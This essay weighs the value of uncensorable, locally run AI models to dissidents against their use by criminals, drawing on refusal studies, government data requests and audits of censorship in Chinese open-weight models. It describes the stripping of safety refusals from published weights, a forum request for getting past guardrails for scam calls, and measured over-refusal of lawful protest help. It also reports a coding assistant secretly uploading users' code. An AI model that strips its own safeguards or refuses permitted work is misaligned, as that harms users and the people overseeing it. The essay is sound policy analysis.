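# Uncensorable AI access: its value to dissidents weighed against its value to criminals

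## What is uncensorable AI access, and who wants it?

Uncensorable AI access means using an artificial intelligence model in a way that no government or company can block, watch or filter. Usually people do this by downloading a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and running it on their own computers.

Two hypothetical people, each with real counterparts, download the same AI model. One is an activist whose government shuts off the internet around elections, and she wants to translate documents without sending them to anyone. *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 6*, published by the Human Rights Foundation, a nonprofit that supports dissidents, describes Google's free downloadable translation models as an essential resource for people in her position. The other person is a fraudster who wants scripts for scam calls. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and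 will never say 'no'* reports that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get past an AI model's guardrails to make such calls, and another user recommended software that removes the guardrails.

Neither user asks permission, and the developer never learns that either exists. Whoever publishes the model can't make it available to one without the other. The case for or against publishing it depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the fraudster could have bought equally good scripts from another fraudster, the release added little harm.

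### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people use it through a website or an app. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Every request goes to the company, which can read and log it, decline it, or close the user's account. A restrictive state (here, a government that blocks political information and punishes those who seek or spread it) can block the website or pressure the company.

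The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's involvement. According to Stanley's *Open vs. Closed* (2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, the first large and powerful open-weight model that people could modify as they wished was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked in 2023. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and this applies to leaks as well as deliberate releases.

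What counts as a suitable computer depends on the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from practical access to it. In early 2025, running the full version of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, took eight specialised processors costing about $256,000. A much smaller DeepSeek model ran on a personal computer. So an activist with a laptop gets a weaker model than the one a company would host for her. She can rent a bigger machine in a data centre, but then she has to trust the company that owns it.

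Developers train most models to decline requests that they judge dangerous or illegal, such as requests for instructions for making explosives. Once a model's weights are public, users can cheaply and permanently remove these safety refusals. They call the resulting unfiltered model "uncensored" or "abliterated".

Political censorship in a model means refusals, omissions or slanted answers on subjects that a government forbids. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the international digital-rights group Access Now, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Access Now accepts that some refusals have legitimate safety reasons, but objects that companies design them opaquely and without human-rights expertise. The user sees only a polite apology, whether the reason for a refusal is political or safety-related.

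### VPNs, Tor and onion services

People in restrictive states already use circumvention tools, software that reaches blocked parts of the internet. The most common is the VPN, or virtual private network, an encrypted connection through a server elsewhere. A user in Tehran connects to a server in Frankfurt, which fetches web pages for her. Her internet provider can see only the connection to Frankfurt, and to the website she appears to be in Frankfurt. *Choosing the VPN That's Right for You*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warns that VPN advertisements vastly oversell the benefits. The VPN company can see which sites she visits, as her internet provider could before. EFF points out elsewhere that law enforcement may also demand the company's logs.

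Tor is a free network designed so that users do not have to trust any single operator in this way. According to the Tor Project, which maintains it, Tor passes traffic through at least three volunteer-run computers, called relays, with a separate layer of encryption for each. The operator of the first relay can see where the user is, and the operator of the last can see where she is going, but neither can see both. An observer on her local network can still see that she is using Tor, according to Coastal Carolina University, and in a restrictive state that may be enough to attract attention.

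Tor can also hide the location of a website. Such a site, called an onion service or hidden service, can be reached only through Tor. The Tor Project illustrates the mechanism with a local newspaper that wants anonymous tips. The newspaper's server connects through Tor to a few relays, called introduction points, and publishes a signed list of them in a directory. A source looks up the list, picks another relay as a meeting place, and tells the server about it through an introduction point. Both sides then connect to the meeting place, each through its own chain of relays. The connection normally uses six relays, and neither side learns where the other is. Criminal sites, such as a market for stolen card numbers, can use the same mechanism.

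### Four properties in one word

"Uncensorable" covers four properties that do not always occur together. Reach means the user can get to the model despite blocking. Privacy means nobody else sees the user's requests. Political openness means the model answers on subjects that a government forbids. The fourth property is whether the model has safety refusals. The table compares five ways of getting AI. One of them, encrypted inference, is a hosted service built so that its operator cannot read the requests or the answers.

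| Way of getting AI | Reach | Privacy | Political openness | No safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | No | No | Depends on the model | No |
| Hosted, through a VPN | While the VPN works | No, the AI company still sees requests | Depends on the model | No |
| Encrypted inference | Only with a circumvention tool | Yes, if the design holds | Depends on the model | Usually no |
| Local open-weight | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless someone gets into the device | Depends on the model | No, until someone removes them |
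| Local unfiltered | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless someone gets into the device | Depends on the model | Yes |

Political openness depends on the model in every row of the table because training shapes what a model will say about Tiananmen Square, wherever it runs. Outsiders can try to remove the censorship only if the model's weights are public, as the search company Perplexity did by retraining DeepSeek's R1. Stanley doubts that such retraining is always thorough, since a developer can also leave forbidden material out of the original training data, which is harder to fix.

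The two local rows differ only in the last column, and any user can switch between the two setups. This is the main difficulty for a developer, because publishing weights is the surest way to give activists reach and privacy but also gives fraudsters everything they need to remove the refusals.

### Who needs which property

Later sections test the hypothesis that activists mostly need reach, privacy and political openness, while criminals benefit most from the absence of safety refusals. If so, developers and governments can look for ways to provide the three things activists need without removing those refusals. Otherwise, every effort to keep refusals in place also makes AI less useful to dissidents.

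The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) fits the hypothesis fairly well. It objects to corporate AI because companies can spy on activists, censor them and cut them off, by default or under state pressure. The system the foundation built lets activists choose between a leading commercial model, whose maker can read their requests, and an encrypted one for sensitive work. The paper does not call for a model without safety refusals. However, the foundation is a single organisation with its own tools to promote.

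The hypothesis also doesn't make the other properties harmless. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy as a benefit of running a model locally for people with sensitive data, but they also list the lack of monitoring as a risk. A service that cannot close accounts is also useful to fraudsters. Unfiltered models have lawful users too. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity researchers, and police who might simulate a terrorist attack.

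The strongest challenge to the hypothesis comes from activists whom AI models refuse to help, most clearly with protest. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, varying only the place names and the word for the government. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests when the setting was China and none when it was a foreign democracy. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% and 24.0% respectively. Requests for help organising people were refused more often than requests for help stating an opinion. Downloading a model does not by itself solve this problem, since two open-weight models small enough to fit on a laptop refused 48.6% of the organising requests and 5.6% of the others. Requests to organise something apolitical drew no extra refusals from these two models.

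The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar gap when it asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical limericks. In its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 34% of requests about the authorities of Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, compared with 14% for five places with freer speech. Claude Opus 4 declined to write a flyer against the Chinese government on the stated grounds that such material could "put individuals at risk". The Board cautions that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to why it refused. Still, the example shows how hard it can be to tell political censorship from a safety refusal. This refusal in effect censored political speech while citing safety, and an activist who meets such refusals has a reason to want them gone.

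She would not need that if developers could drop the bad refusals and keep the good ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and poems, so such refusals are avoidable. It is less clear whether models can be selective. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on invented requests for help with evading a rule. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception, and models declined 75.4% of these. In one, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asked for help; one chatbot gave usable advice and another refused. Many of the other cases concern landlords and employers, so the 75.4% figure is weak evidence about dissidents in particular. An automated check also flagged 57.4% of the cases as needing knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but models still declined 59.6% of the rest. The most helpful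 model, Grok 4, was more permissive rather than more selective, which suits fraudsters as well as activists. It assisted with 58.0% of the requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of the requests to evade good ones.

Digital security looks like a milder problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those without them. An activist who asks whether a strange message has put spyware on her phone may well use the same words, though the competition did not test that.

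AI moderation can also flag accounts of violence. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, fed Wikipedia articles on 421 topics to several AI systems. OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that screens text, flagged material on human rights violations in Turkmenistan, and violence was the stated reason for 81.5% of everything it flagged. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but encyclopedia prose is mild, and a torture survivor's testimony might be refused or flagged more often. Because the company runs this kind of filter, an activist can avoid it by running an open-weight model locally, though the model's trained refusals would remain.

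All these rates go out of date quickly. Dai and colleagues measured 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for its successor GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced many of those in the other tests. A larger limitation is that the researchers wrote or collected requests and did not observe activists at work. The protest results are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because the refusals are concentrated on the countries where activists face the greatest danger.

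### Why look at Tor and VPNs

There is little direct evidence about the users of local models because the models run offline and send no logs to the developer. Michigan Public could therefore offer only anecdotes about how people use them.

Tor and VPNs are the closest substitute for uncensorable AI access. They also give anyone who installs them private access to blocked material, whatever their purpose, and both dissidents and criminals use them. Researchers have had two decades to measure who uses these tools and observe how restrictive states respond. This history is also relevant to the gateway effect, in which people get a circumvention tool for one purpose, often entertainment, and then come across long-censored political information. The comparison is weaker for safety refusals, because a VPN carries existing material while a model writes new text and gives advice, and Tor has no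 equivalent to a model's refusals.

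## What do activists gain from AI models they can run themselves?

Much of the direct evidence about dissidents and AI comes from the Human Rights Foundation, whose chief strategy officer, Alex Gladstein, also argues that dissidents should be able to run models themselves. His *Journal of Democracy* essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) opens with a dissident alone at her laptop at night who needs a plan for the next day's protest.

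If an activist uses ChatGPT or Claude to make a plan, the company can read it. A government can then request the plan from the company, and a spy or rogue employee can steal it. She may also be unable to pay, because hosted models generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts. Gladstein thinks this requirement excludes billions of people. With an open-weight model, she downloads a file once, pays nobody, and keeps the plan on her own machine. Gladstein concludes that open weights are "the only way" a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime.

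### Who reads what users type?

Governments ask AI companies for user data far more often than they used to. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 requests for content, which includes what users type and what the model answers. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data in 62 of those cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the first half of 2026. Requests for other data, such as names and email addresses, rose from 57 to 620 over the same period.

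Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content and 20 for account details, and it provided data in response to both content requests and 7 of the account requests. It reports American national-security demands separately, after a one-year delay and only as a range.

Gladstein cites OpenAI's transparency reports when he writes that AI companies comply with government requests in order to stay in business in some countries. AI chatbots have more than a billion users, so the average user has little to fear from these requests. A dissident is not an average user, but the totals in the reports do not show whether any government was looking for one. They would look the same if nearly every request came from American police.

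OpenAI's (2026) policy on foreign government demands for user data is fairly strict on paper. A demand must be legally binding in the country that makes it, and disclosure must be consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the government has to go through the American legal system, usually under a treaty. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional. A prosecutor in Tehran would struggle to meet these conditions, but a dissident still has to trust OpenAI to apply them, and they don't protect the data from theft.

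Exposure that involves no government is better documented. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. The report draws on leaked documents and real prompts seen by the news site 404 Media. Most major chatbots are also trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out (Barrett, 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*). So Gladstein is right that activists should not put a protest plan into ChatGPT, even if the regime never asks OpenAI for their data.

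### Payment and location

The payment argument is weaker. ChatGPT and Claude have free versions that need no card. For the paid versions, the Human Rights Foundation's own toolkit, *AI for Individual Rights*, recommends a go-between called PayPerQ, which accepts bitcoin, requires no account, and mixes each user's questions with other people's before sending them to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. This hides the user's identity, but the questions themselves remain visible, and a plan that names the organisers may still identify the user. Still, a dissident who can get bitcoin can buy access to a leading hosted model, and one who can't may also struggle to afford a computer that runs a good local model.

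Location is a more serious barrier. As of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models to users in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Dissidents there have to get past the companies' restrictions as well as the censor's. A VPN may get past both, but only until the company notices and closes the account.

The US government can cut people off too. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, after identifying vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government later lifted the restrictions but could reimpose them. In the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). An Iranian exile in Oslo who relied on Anthropic's best model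 would have lost access to it, while a model on her own disk would have kept working. The risk of such a cutoff seems a stronger reason to want open weights than the credit card.

Gladstein overstates two other claims. Restrictive states can block sites like Hugging Face, although he writes that no one can stop people downloading a model from one. OpenAI and Google were among more than 130 companies that urged Washington not to restrict open weights, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*, although he says that the top American AI companies oppose open weights.

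### The training camps and what activists built

Until January 2026 the foundation's AI programme mainly investigated how dictators use AI. It changed its focus when OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, became popular. A personal agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as writing code, editing files and contacting people. The agent and the model are separate, so the same agent can use Claude one day and a local model the next.

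The foundation worked with a company called Finite to develop its own version of such an agent, and set up three-day, in-person Agent Camps to teach dissidents to use it. Gladstein writes that by November the foundation had worked with dozens of leading rights advocates, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. The advocates describe the software they want in ordinary language and the agent writes it. Gladstein has seen activists make online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and protocols for communicating when the internet is down.

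Some of these projects are public. Before the camps began, the Togolese activist Farida Nabourema used AI to build a virtual museum about Sylvanus Olympio, Togo's only democratically elected president, who died in a coup in 1963. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) describes the museum's quizzes and lesson plans for teachers. López led the creation of Agora, which the World Liberty Congress (2026) launched in June. Dissidents and political prisoners can use the platform to raise money from abroad. The software company Soapbox developed Agora, so it is poor evidence of what activists can make on their own. Two hackathons that Gladstein (2026) describes in a post on the social network Nostr are better evidence. In January professional developers built the tools for activists, but by May the activists were leading the work, with developers helping.

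This suggests that agents save activists time and money, but how much activists achieve with them is less clear. An app for prisoners' families helps only if the families find it and trust it. Gladstein's statement that advocates are "dramatically" scaling their work is his impression, and he runs the programme. No count of dissident users exists. The number of people trained leaves out dissidents who use AI elsewhere, and download figures don't show who uses the models.

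### Which model did the work?

Most of the programme did not depend on local models. Gladstein's June post describes three arrangements. Newcomers may start by using a leading commercial model for harmless or fun projects. Graduates of the camps use a "private" mode, in which an open-weight model runs on someone else's server inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that the operator cannot see into. The local mode was still a test, in which the foundation and Finite ran an unfiltered model on about $4,500 of equipment that could serve a dozen people. Gladstein called it extremely useful for research.

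The named products could have been built with any of the three. A museum and a fundraising site are meant for the public, so a company that reads the prompts used to build them learns little that visitors won't soon see. Even an app for prisoners' families can be built with a hosted model, as long as nobody pastes in the families' names. The programme is therefore decent evidence that AI helps activists, but only weak evidence that they need to run it themselves.

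Activists have more need of a local model for material they never intend to publish, such as a protest plan or a witness's name. The foundation's toolkit makes a similar distinction, advising people who use services like ChatGPT to type only what they would be willing to see in a newspaper. Unlike a hosted service, a local model also works when the government has turned off the internet.

### How good is a model that fits on a laptop?

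The main constraint is memory, which must hold a model's weights for the model to run at a useful speed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Users can compress them to half a byte each, which reduces the total to about 14 gigabytes with some loss of quality.

Micah Lee, a software and security engineer, has compared larger open-weight models with commercial ones from personal use, and favours models from the Chinese company Z.ai (Lee 2026, *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The table lists Lee's judgements, which are informal opinions rather than benchmark results, beside the foundation's.

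| Equipment | Example | Reported ability |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Small models, through apps such as Atomic Chat | Too weak for the personal agents activists need, according to Gladstein |
| High-end laptop | Qwen 3.8 27B | Would have competed with the best commercial models a year earlier, according to a researcher whom the Human Rights Foundation quotes |
| About $4,500 of equipment | An unfiltered model | Useful for research by a dozen people, according to Gladstein |
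| Desktop with 512 GB of memory | GLM-5.3-Flash | Similar to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Lee |
| Hardware beyond most individuals | GLM-5.3 | Level with Claude Opus 5.5 for software engineering, according to Lee |

People who say that open models have nearly caught up usually mean the last row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, and Lee gives a similar figure. For models that people run on their own devices, *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Hazy Research, a Stanford group that works on local AI, puts the gap at 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. A year-old model can still translate a document or draft a press release. The gap matters more for an agent that has to work through a long task without losing track of it.

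Phones are a bigger problem for Gladstein's argument, because an activist who owns only a phone can't do what his dissident does with a laptop. He calls local AI the "holy grail" and admits that it is still at an early stage. A panellist at an AI Engineer (2026) conference was more optimistic, saying that a small Qwen model on an iPhone matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, but the panel gave no like-for-like test. Even if the claim is right, running an agent is harder than answering questions well.

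Sharing a machine also lowers the cost per person. Twelve people splitting the foundation's $4,500 machine would pay $375 each, about the price of nineteen months of a $20 monthly subscription to an encrypted service. The subscription gives access to larger models, and nobody has to hide a machine.

### Is running a model yourself the only safe way?

The foundation's advice suggests that activists don't need to run models themselves. Its toolkit recommends two encrypted services, Maple and Tinfoil, and its camp graduates use another. All three run a model in a sealed environment on a remote server, so a dissident with an ordinary laptop or phone can use a strong model without showing the operator her requests.

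A narrower version of Gladstein's claim holds. These services run open-weight models because they have no access to the weights of Claude or of OpenAI's leading models, and without open weights they would have had little to offer. But this dependence on open weights results from the companies' choices. OpenAI or Anthropic could run a closed model in a sealed environment themselves, giving the dissident the same privacy without anyone publishing the weights. If they did, privacy alone would no longer justify a release that also lets fraudsters remove the refusals. The Human Rights Foundation came close to this position in its July article when it argued that open-weight models must become the standard, or at least become available at scale in such environments.

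Encrypted services also have limits. Tinfoil says it cannot read users' prompts, but the Human Rights Foundation describes this only as the company's claim, which depends on the security of the hardware. The services also need an internet connection, which a state can cut. A local model is still safer for someone who expects a shutdown or faces an intelligence service able to break into the sealed hardware.

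### Do safety refusals get in activists' way?

*On the Coming Wave of Activist AIs*, a May 2026 talk by Micah Bornfree, who helped come up with the idea for Occupy Wall Street, describes a request that ChatGPT refused. Bornfree asked how to persuade an apathetic 20-year-old woman from a Republican family to vote Democrat, and ChatGPT replied that it could not "craft targeted persuasion" to make a specific person vote for either party. Bornfree had earlier consulted for OpenAI, testing whether its models gave out tips on persuasion, so the refusal looks like deliberate policy. One reason for such a policy is that someone who sends the same request about a million voters is running an influence campaign. But the model also refused to help with persuading one person at a time, which activists have always done.

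This is only one request, made in a democracy. The tests by Liu and colleagues and by the Oversight Board, described earlier, suggest that refusals are common when the target is an authoritarian government, but nobody has measured how often activists meet them in their work.

Bornfree built a small model, Outcry, instead of removing every refusal from an existing one. Outcry was trained on thousands of activist pamphlets and about 9,000 conversations about activism, and it runs on a four-year-old phone. Bornfree asked it reformist, neutral and revolutionary questions, looked at which parts of the network responded differently, and amplified the parts associated with radical politics. Bornfree wanted it to help win someone over to a movement but still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. If this works, activists can remove the refusals that obstruct them and keep the rest. However, Bornfree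 gave no test results in the talk and was promoting the app.

Monitoring by AI companies can also interrupt activists' security work. Lee complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have a second AI system read each session and stop it if the user seems to be hacking, and that false alarms happen all the time. Both companies offer less restricted versions to people they approve, but a dissident who has to hide her name can hardly apply. An ordinary open-weight model comes without this monitor.

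Lee has also used a model without the refusals. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) describes using an unfiltered DeepSeek model on Maple to research a leaked database of about 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. This is useful evidence because Lee has no ties to Maple and the work is sensitive. But Lee adds that open-weight models "rarely block you anyway", so the ordinary version might have done just as well. By contrast, the laptop-sized models in the Liu study refused almost half of the requests to organise protests. The difference is most likely due to the subject matter, since Lee was asking about software and data.

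The foundation also offers unfiltered models, and visitors to the Oslo Freedom Forum in June could try one that ran locally. Gladstein praises the foundation's unfiltered model for research but does not mention a task that an ordinary model had refused. On this evidence, some activists have good reason to want a model that helps them organise and persuade. None of the activists in these cases needed help with fraud or weapons, so a model with only the political refusals removed would have served them all.

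### What can still go wrong

Running a model locally keeps a dissident's records on her own computer instead of a company's server. If the police seize her laptop and get her to unlock it, they can read any conversations the app has saved, along with the documents she gave it. The foundation's toolkit says that no option is more private than a local model on a computer with no internet connection. That advice is good for avoiding remote surveillance, but it doesn't help if the police search the computer.

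Agents can take actions, which adds risks that a chatbot does not have. Lee warns that an agent could delete files, share data or make a computer less secure, and suggests running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the files the agent needs. The foundation's toolkit states that "Agents are not privacy tools." It advises users not to give agents sensitive information, passwords or private files, and to run them on a separate device, such as an old laptop. This advice is hard to reconcile with Gladstein's opening scene, in which a downloaded assistant plans a protest. A local model keeps the request on the laptop, but the agent using the model may search the web or take instructions through Telegram, which may be able to read them.

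The foundation's own system had a similar gap, because its encryption covered the model but not the server that ran the agent software. In June, Gladstein wrote that the next step was to move that server into the sealed environment, so that no one could see what activists were doing. Lee describes a worse case, in which Z.ai's coding assistant secretly uploaded users' source code to a cloud service. Z.ai's open-weight models can't do that by themselves, because weights are only a file of numbers. A dissident therefore has to check the app as carefully as the model.

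The model can also be wrong. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 themes of Russian propaganda, such as the claim that Russia is rescuing children from Ukraine. According to the Human Rights Foundation, open-weight models were among the weakest at resisting the propaganda. The most advanced model from the French company Mistral came 47th and scored under 40%, so an activist who chooses a European model to avoid Chinese political censorship may get Russian propaganda instead. Mistakes about practical matters may be more dangerous. If she uses a small model on an offline laptop and it wrongly identifies a march as legal or a messaging app as secure, she has no easy way to check before she acts.

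## Do open models answer the questions that authoritarian states forbid?

A dissident in China can download a model to keep her questions private and still get the answers her government wants. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, and Chinese rules require AI services to keep forbidden political content out of their answers. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen, which has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Hong Kong in 2019. The Human Rights Foundation told its readers about Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a high-end laptop, but warned that it might come with the Chinese Communist Party's censorship and propaganda.

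### How censorship gets into a model

Some of the censorship in a model's answers comes from its training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) points out that decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese-language text, so a model trained on that text has gaps. State media fills some of them. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. When the researchers trained an open-weight model further on such material, its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders became more positive. American models have the problem too. According to Fortune, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when the question was in Chinese.

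Next, the developer trains the model how to answer, and can teach it to refuse a question, change the subject or praise the government. According to the China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to refuse sensitive questions and to speak positively about anything related to China. Both stages of training change the weights, so the downloaded model keeps their effects.

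A hosted model may also have a filter that checks prompts and answers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reported in 2024 that keyword filters make the user restart the conversation after a mention of a leader's name or Tiananmen. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot erase the conversation. These filters don't affect people who run the weights on their own computers.

A dissident who runs DeepSeek's R1 on her own computer avoids any filter on DeepSeek's website, but not the censorship in the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that R1 censored political questions in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its answers did the same. A website filter could not explain why the smaller models censor too.

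### How much do Chinese models censor?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 questions about less sensitive topics, so lower capability is unlikely to explain the Chinese models' refusals.

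False answers are harder to spot than refusals, because a refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts or got them wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for demanding political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

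Most of these models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu reached them through online interfaces, so some of the refusals may have come from filters. Interpretic AI's test of Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the dissident's situation because the company worked with the weights directly. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic asked the same questions in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. That model classified 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) as censored.

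That figure needs some caution because Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether a person had checked its work. On 31 October Interpretic also released its own version of the model with the censorship removed, so a high number was good publicity. By 1 November anoni.net had found no independent replication. The difference between 36% and 86.7% also doesn't show that Chinese models have become more censored, since Pan and Xu counted only refusals, and a model can give a censored answer without refusing.

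Other tests also find heavy censorship, though the numbers vary with the model and the questions. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports on a September benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused.

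Counting refusals would miss much of this suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals. It also compared the model's answers with the reasoning that preceded them, and the two differed most when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. This suggests that the model often had the information and left it out of its answer.

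### When the model writes the code

Activists also use AI to build apps, and a model's politics might affect those apps. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs models, repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text. Hirundo changed only the sentence that named the client. According to anoni.net, nearly half of the apps written for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

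Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone created this gap on purpose. The company also chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11, so the true effect is probably smaller. The neutral result should worry activists more than the gap. If a third of the apps leak regardless of who the client is, someone needs to check the code before a prisoner's family types anything into the app.

### Does it help to ask in another language?

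Whether an open model answers often depends on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, and it showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. The research project SpeechMap found a similar pattern in Qwen3, whose censorship was most thorough in Chinese and patchy in Finnish.

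Asking in English doesn't always get a more open answer. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes asking Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages perceptions, while the English answer was more guided. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a Reporters Without Borders test of hosted Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found that changing the language did not get around the censorship. Filters might explain that result, in which case a downloaded model would do better. Either way, the advice to ask in English doesn't help someone who reads only Chinese.

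### Does it matter which government she opposes?

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. Models from all three groups censored to some extent, but mostly on subjects that were sensitive for the developer's home audience. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models likewise refused far more often when a request concerned China. An Iranian may therefore get franker answers about her own government from Qwen than a Chinese user gets about his. Those answers may still not be neutral, because according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, the Chinese Communist Party's framing also appears in Chinese models' answers about other countries.

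The Estonian study of Russian propaganda is a useful comparison because it tested models from several countries on another state's claims. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the Institute of the Estonian Language asked each model 75 questions in three languages. Some questions were neutral, and others were biased or manipulative. Each answer got a score from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5.

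Anthropic's Claude models came first, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured related models, although disinformation experts validated its scoring. Mistral's best model came 47th. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the institute considered all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda. Mistral replied that it invests continuously in detecting disinformation.

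Openness alone does not explain why the Human Rights Foundation's summary put open-weight models among the weakest, since Nemotron 3 is also open-weight and came near the top. Mistral is a French company with no Russian censor to obey, so its models more likely absorbed propaganda from their training text or went along with leading questions. Qwen did well on questions about Russia, but that doesn't show that its answers about Tiananmen can be trusted.

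There is little similar evidence on how the newest American and European open-weight models handle Chinese subjects. The American open-weight models in Pan and Xu's study were versions of Llama 2, from 2023, which hardly ever refused. CAISI compared Kimi with GPT-5, whose weights are closed. American open-weight models released in 2026, such as Inkling, probably censor less about China than Qwen does, because their developers have no Chinese regulator to satisfy. They may still repeat some state media, since the *Nature* study found its influence in American models.

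### Can outsiders remove the censorship?

Outsiders can remove most of the censorship, at least by their own measurements. The table gives results for three altered models. The percentages in the first two rows are the share of answers that a test counted as censored (for Hirundo, also as biased or propaganda). Those in the third row are the share of political questions that the model refused.

| Altered model | Before | After | Result for safety refusals |
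|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI's Qwen3.8-27B | 86.7% | 3.5% | None given |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder-30B | 46.6% | 4.0% | None given |
| Chinese model in *Refusal Steering* | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% on a standard safety test |

Interpretic and Hirundo each tested a model it had altered and published itself. Hirundo also wrote its own 500 questions, and it repairs models for paying organisations. Interpretic describes its change only as a "targeted weight edit" and has released no paper or code. It tested the political questions only in Chinese, so an exile who writes in English may not get the same improvement.

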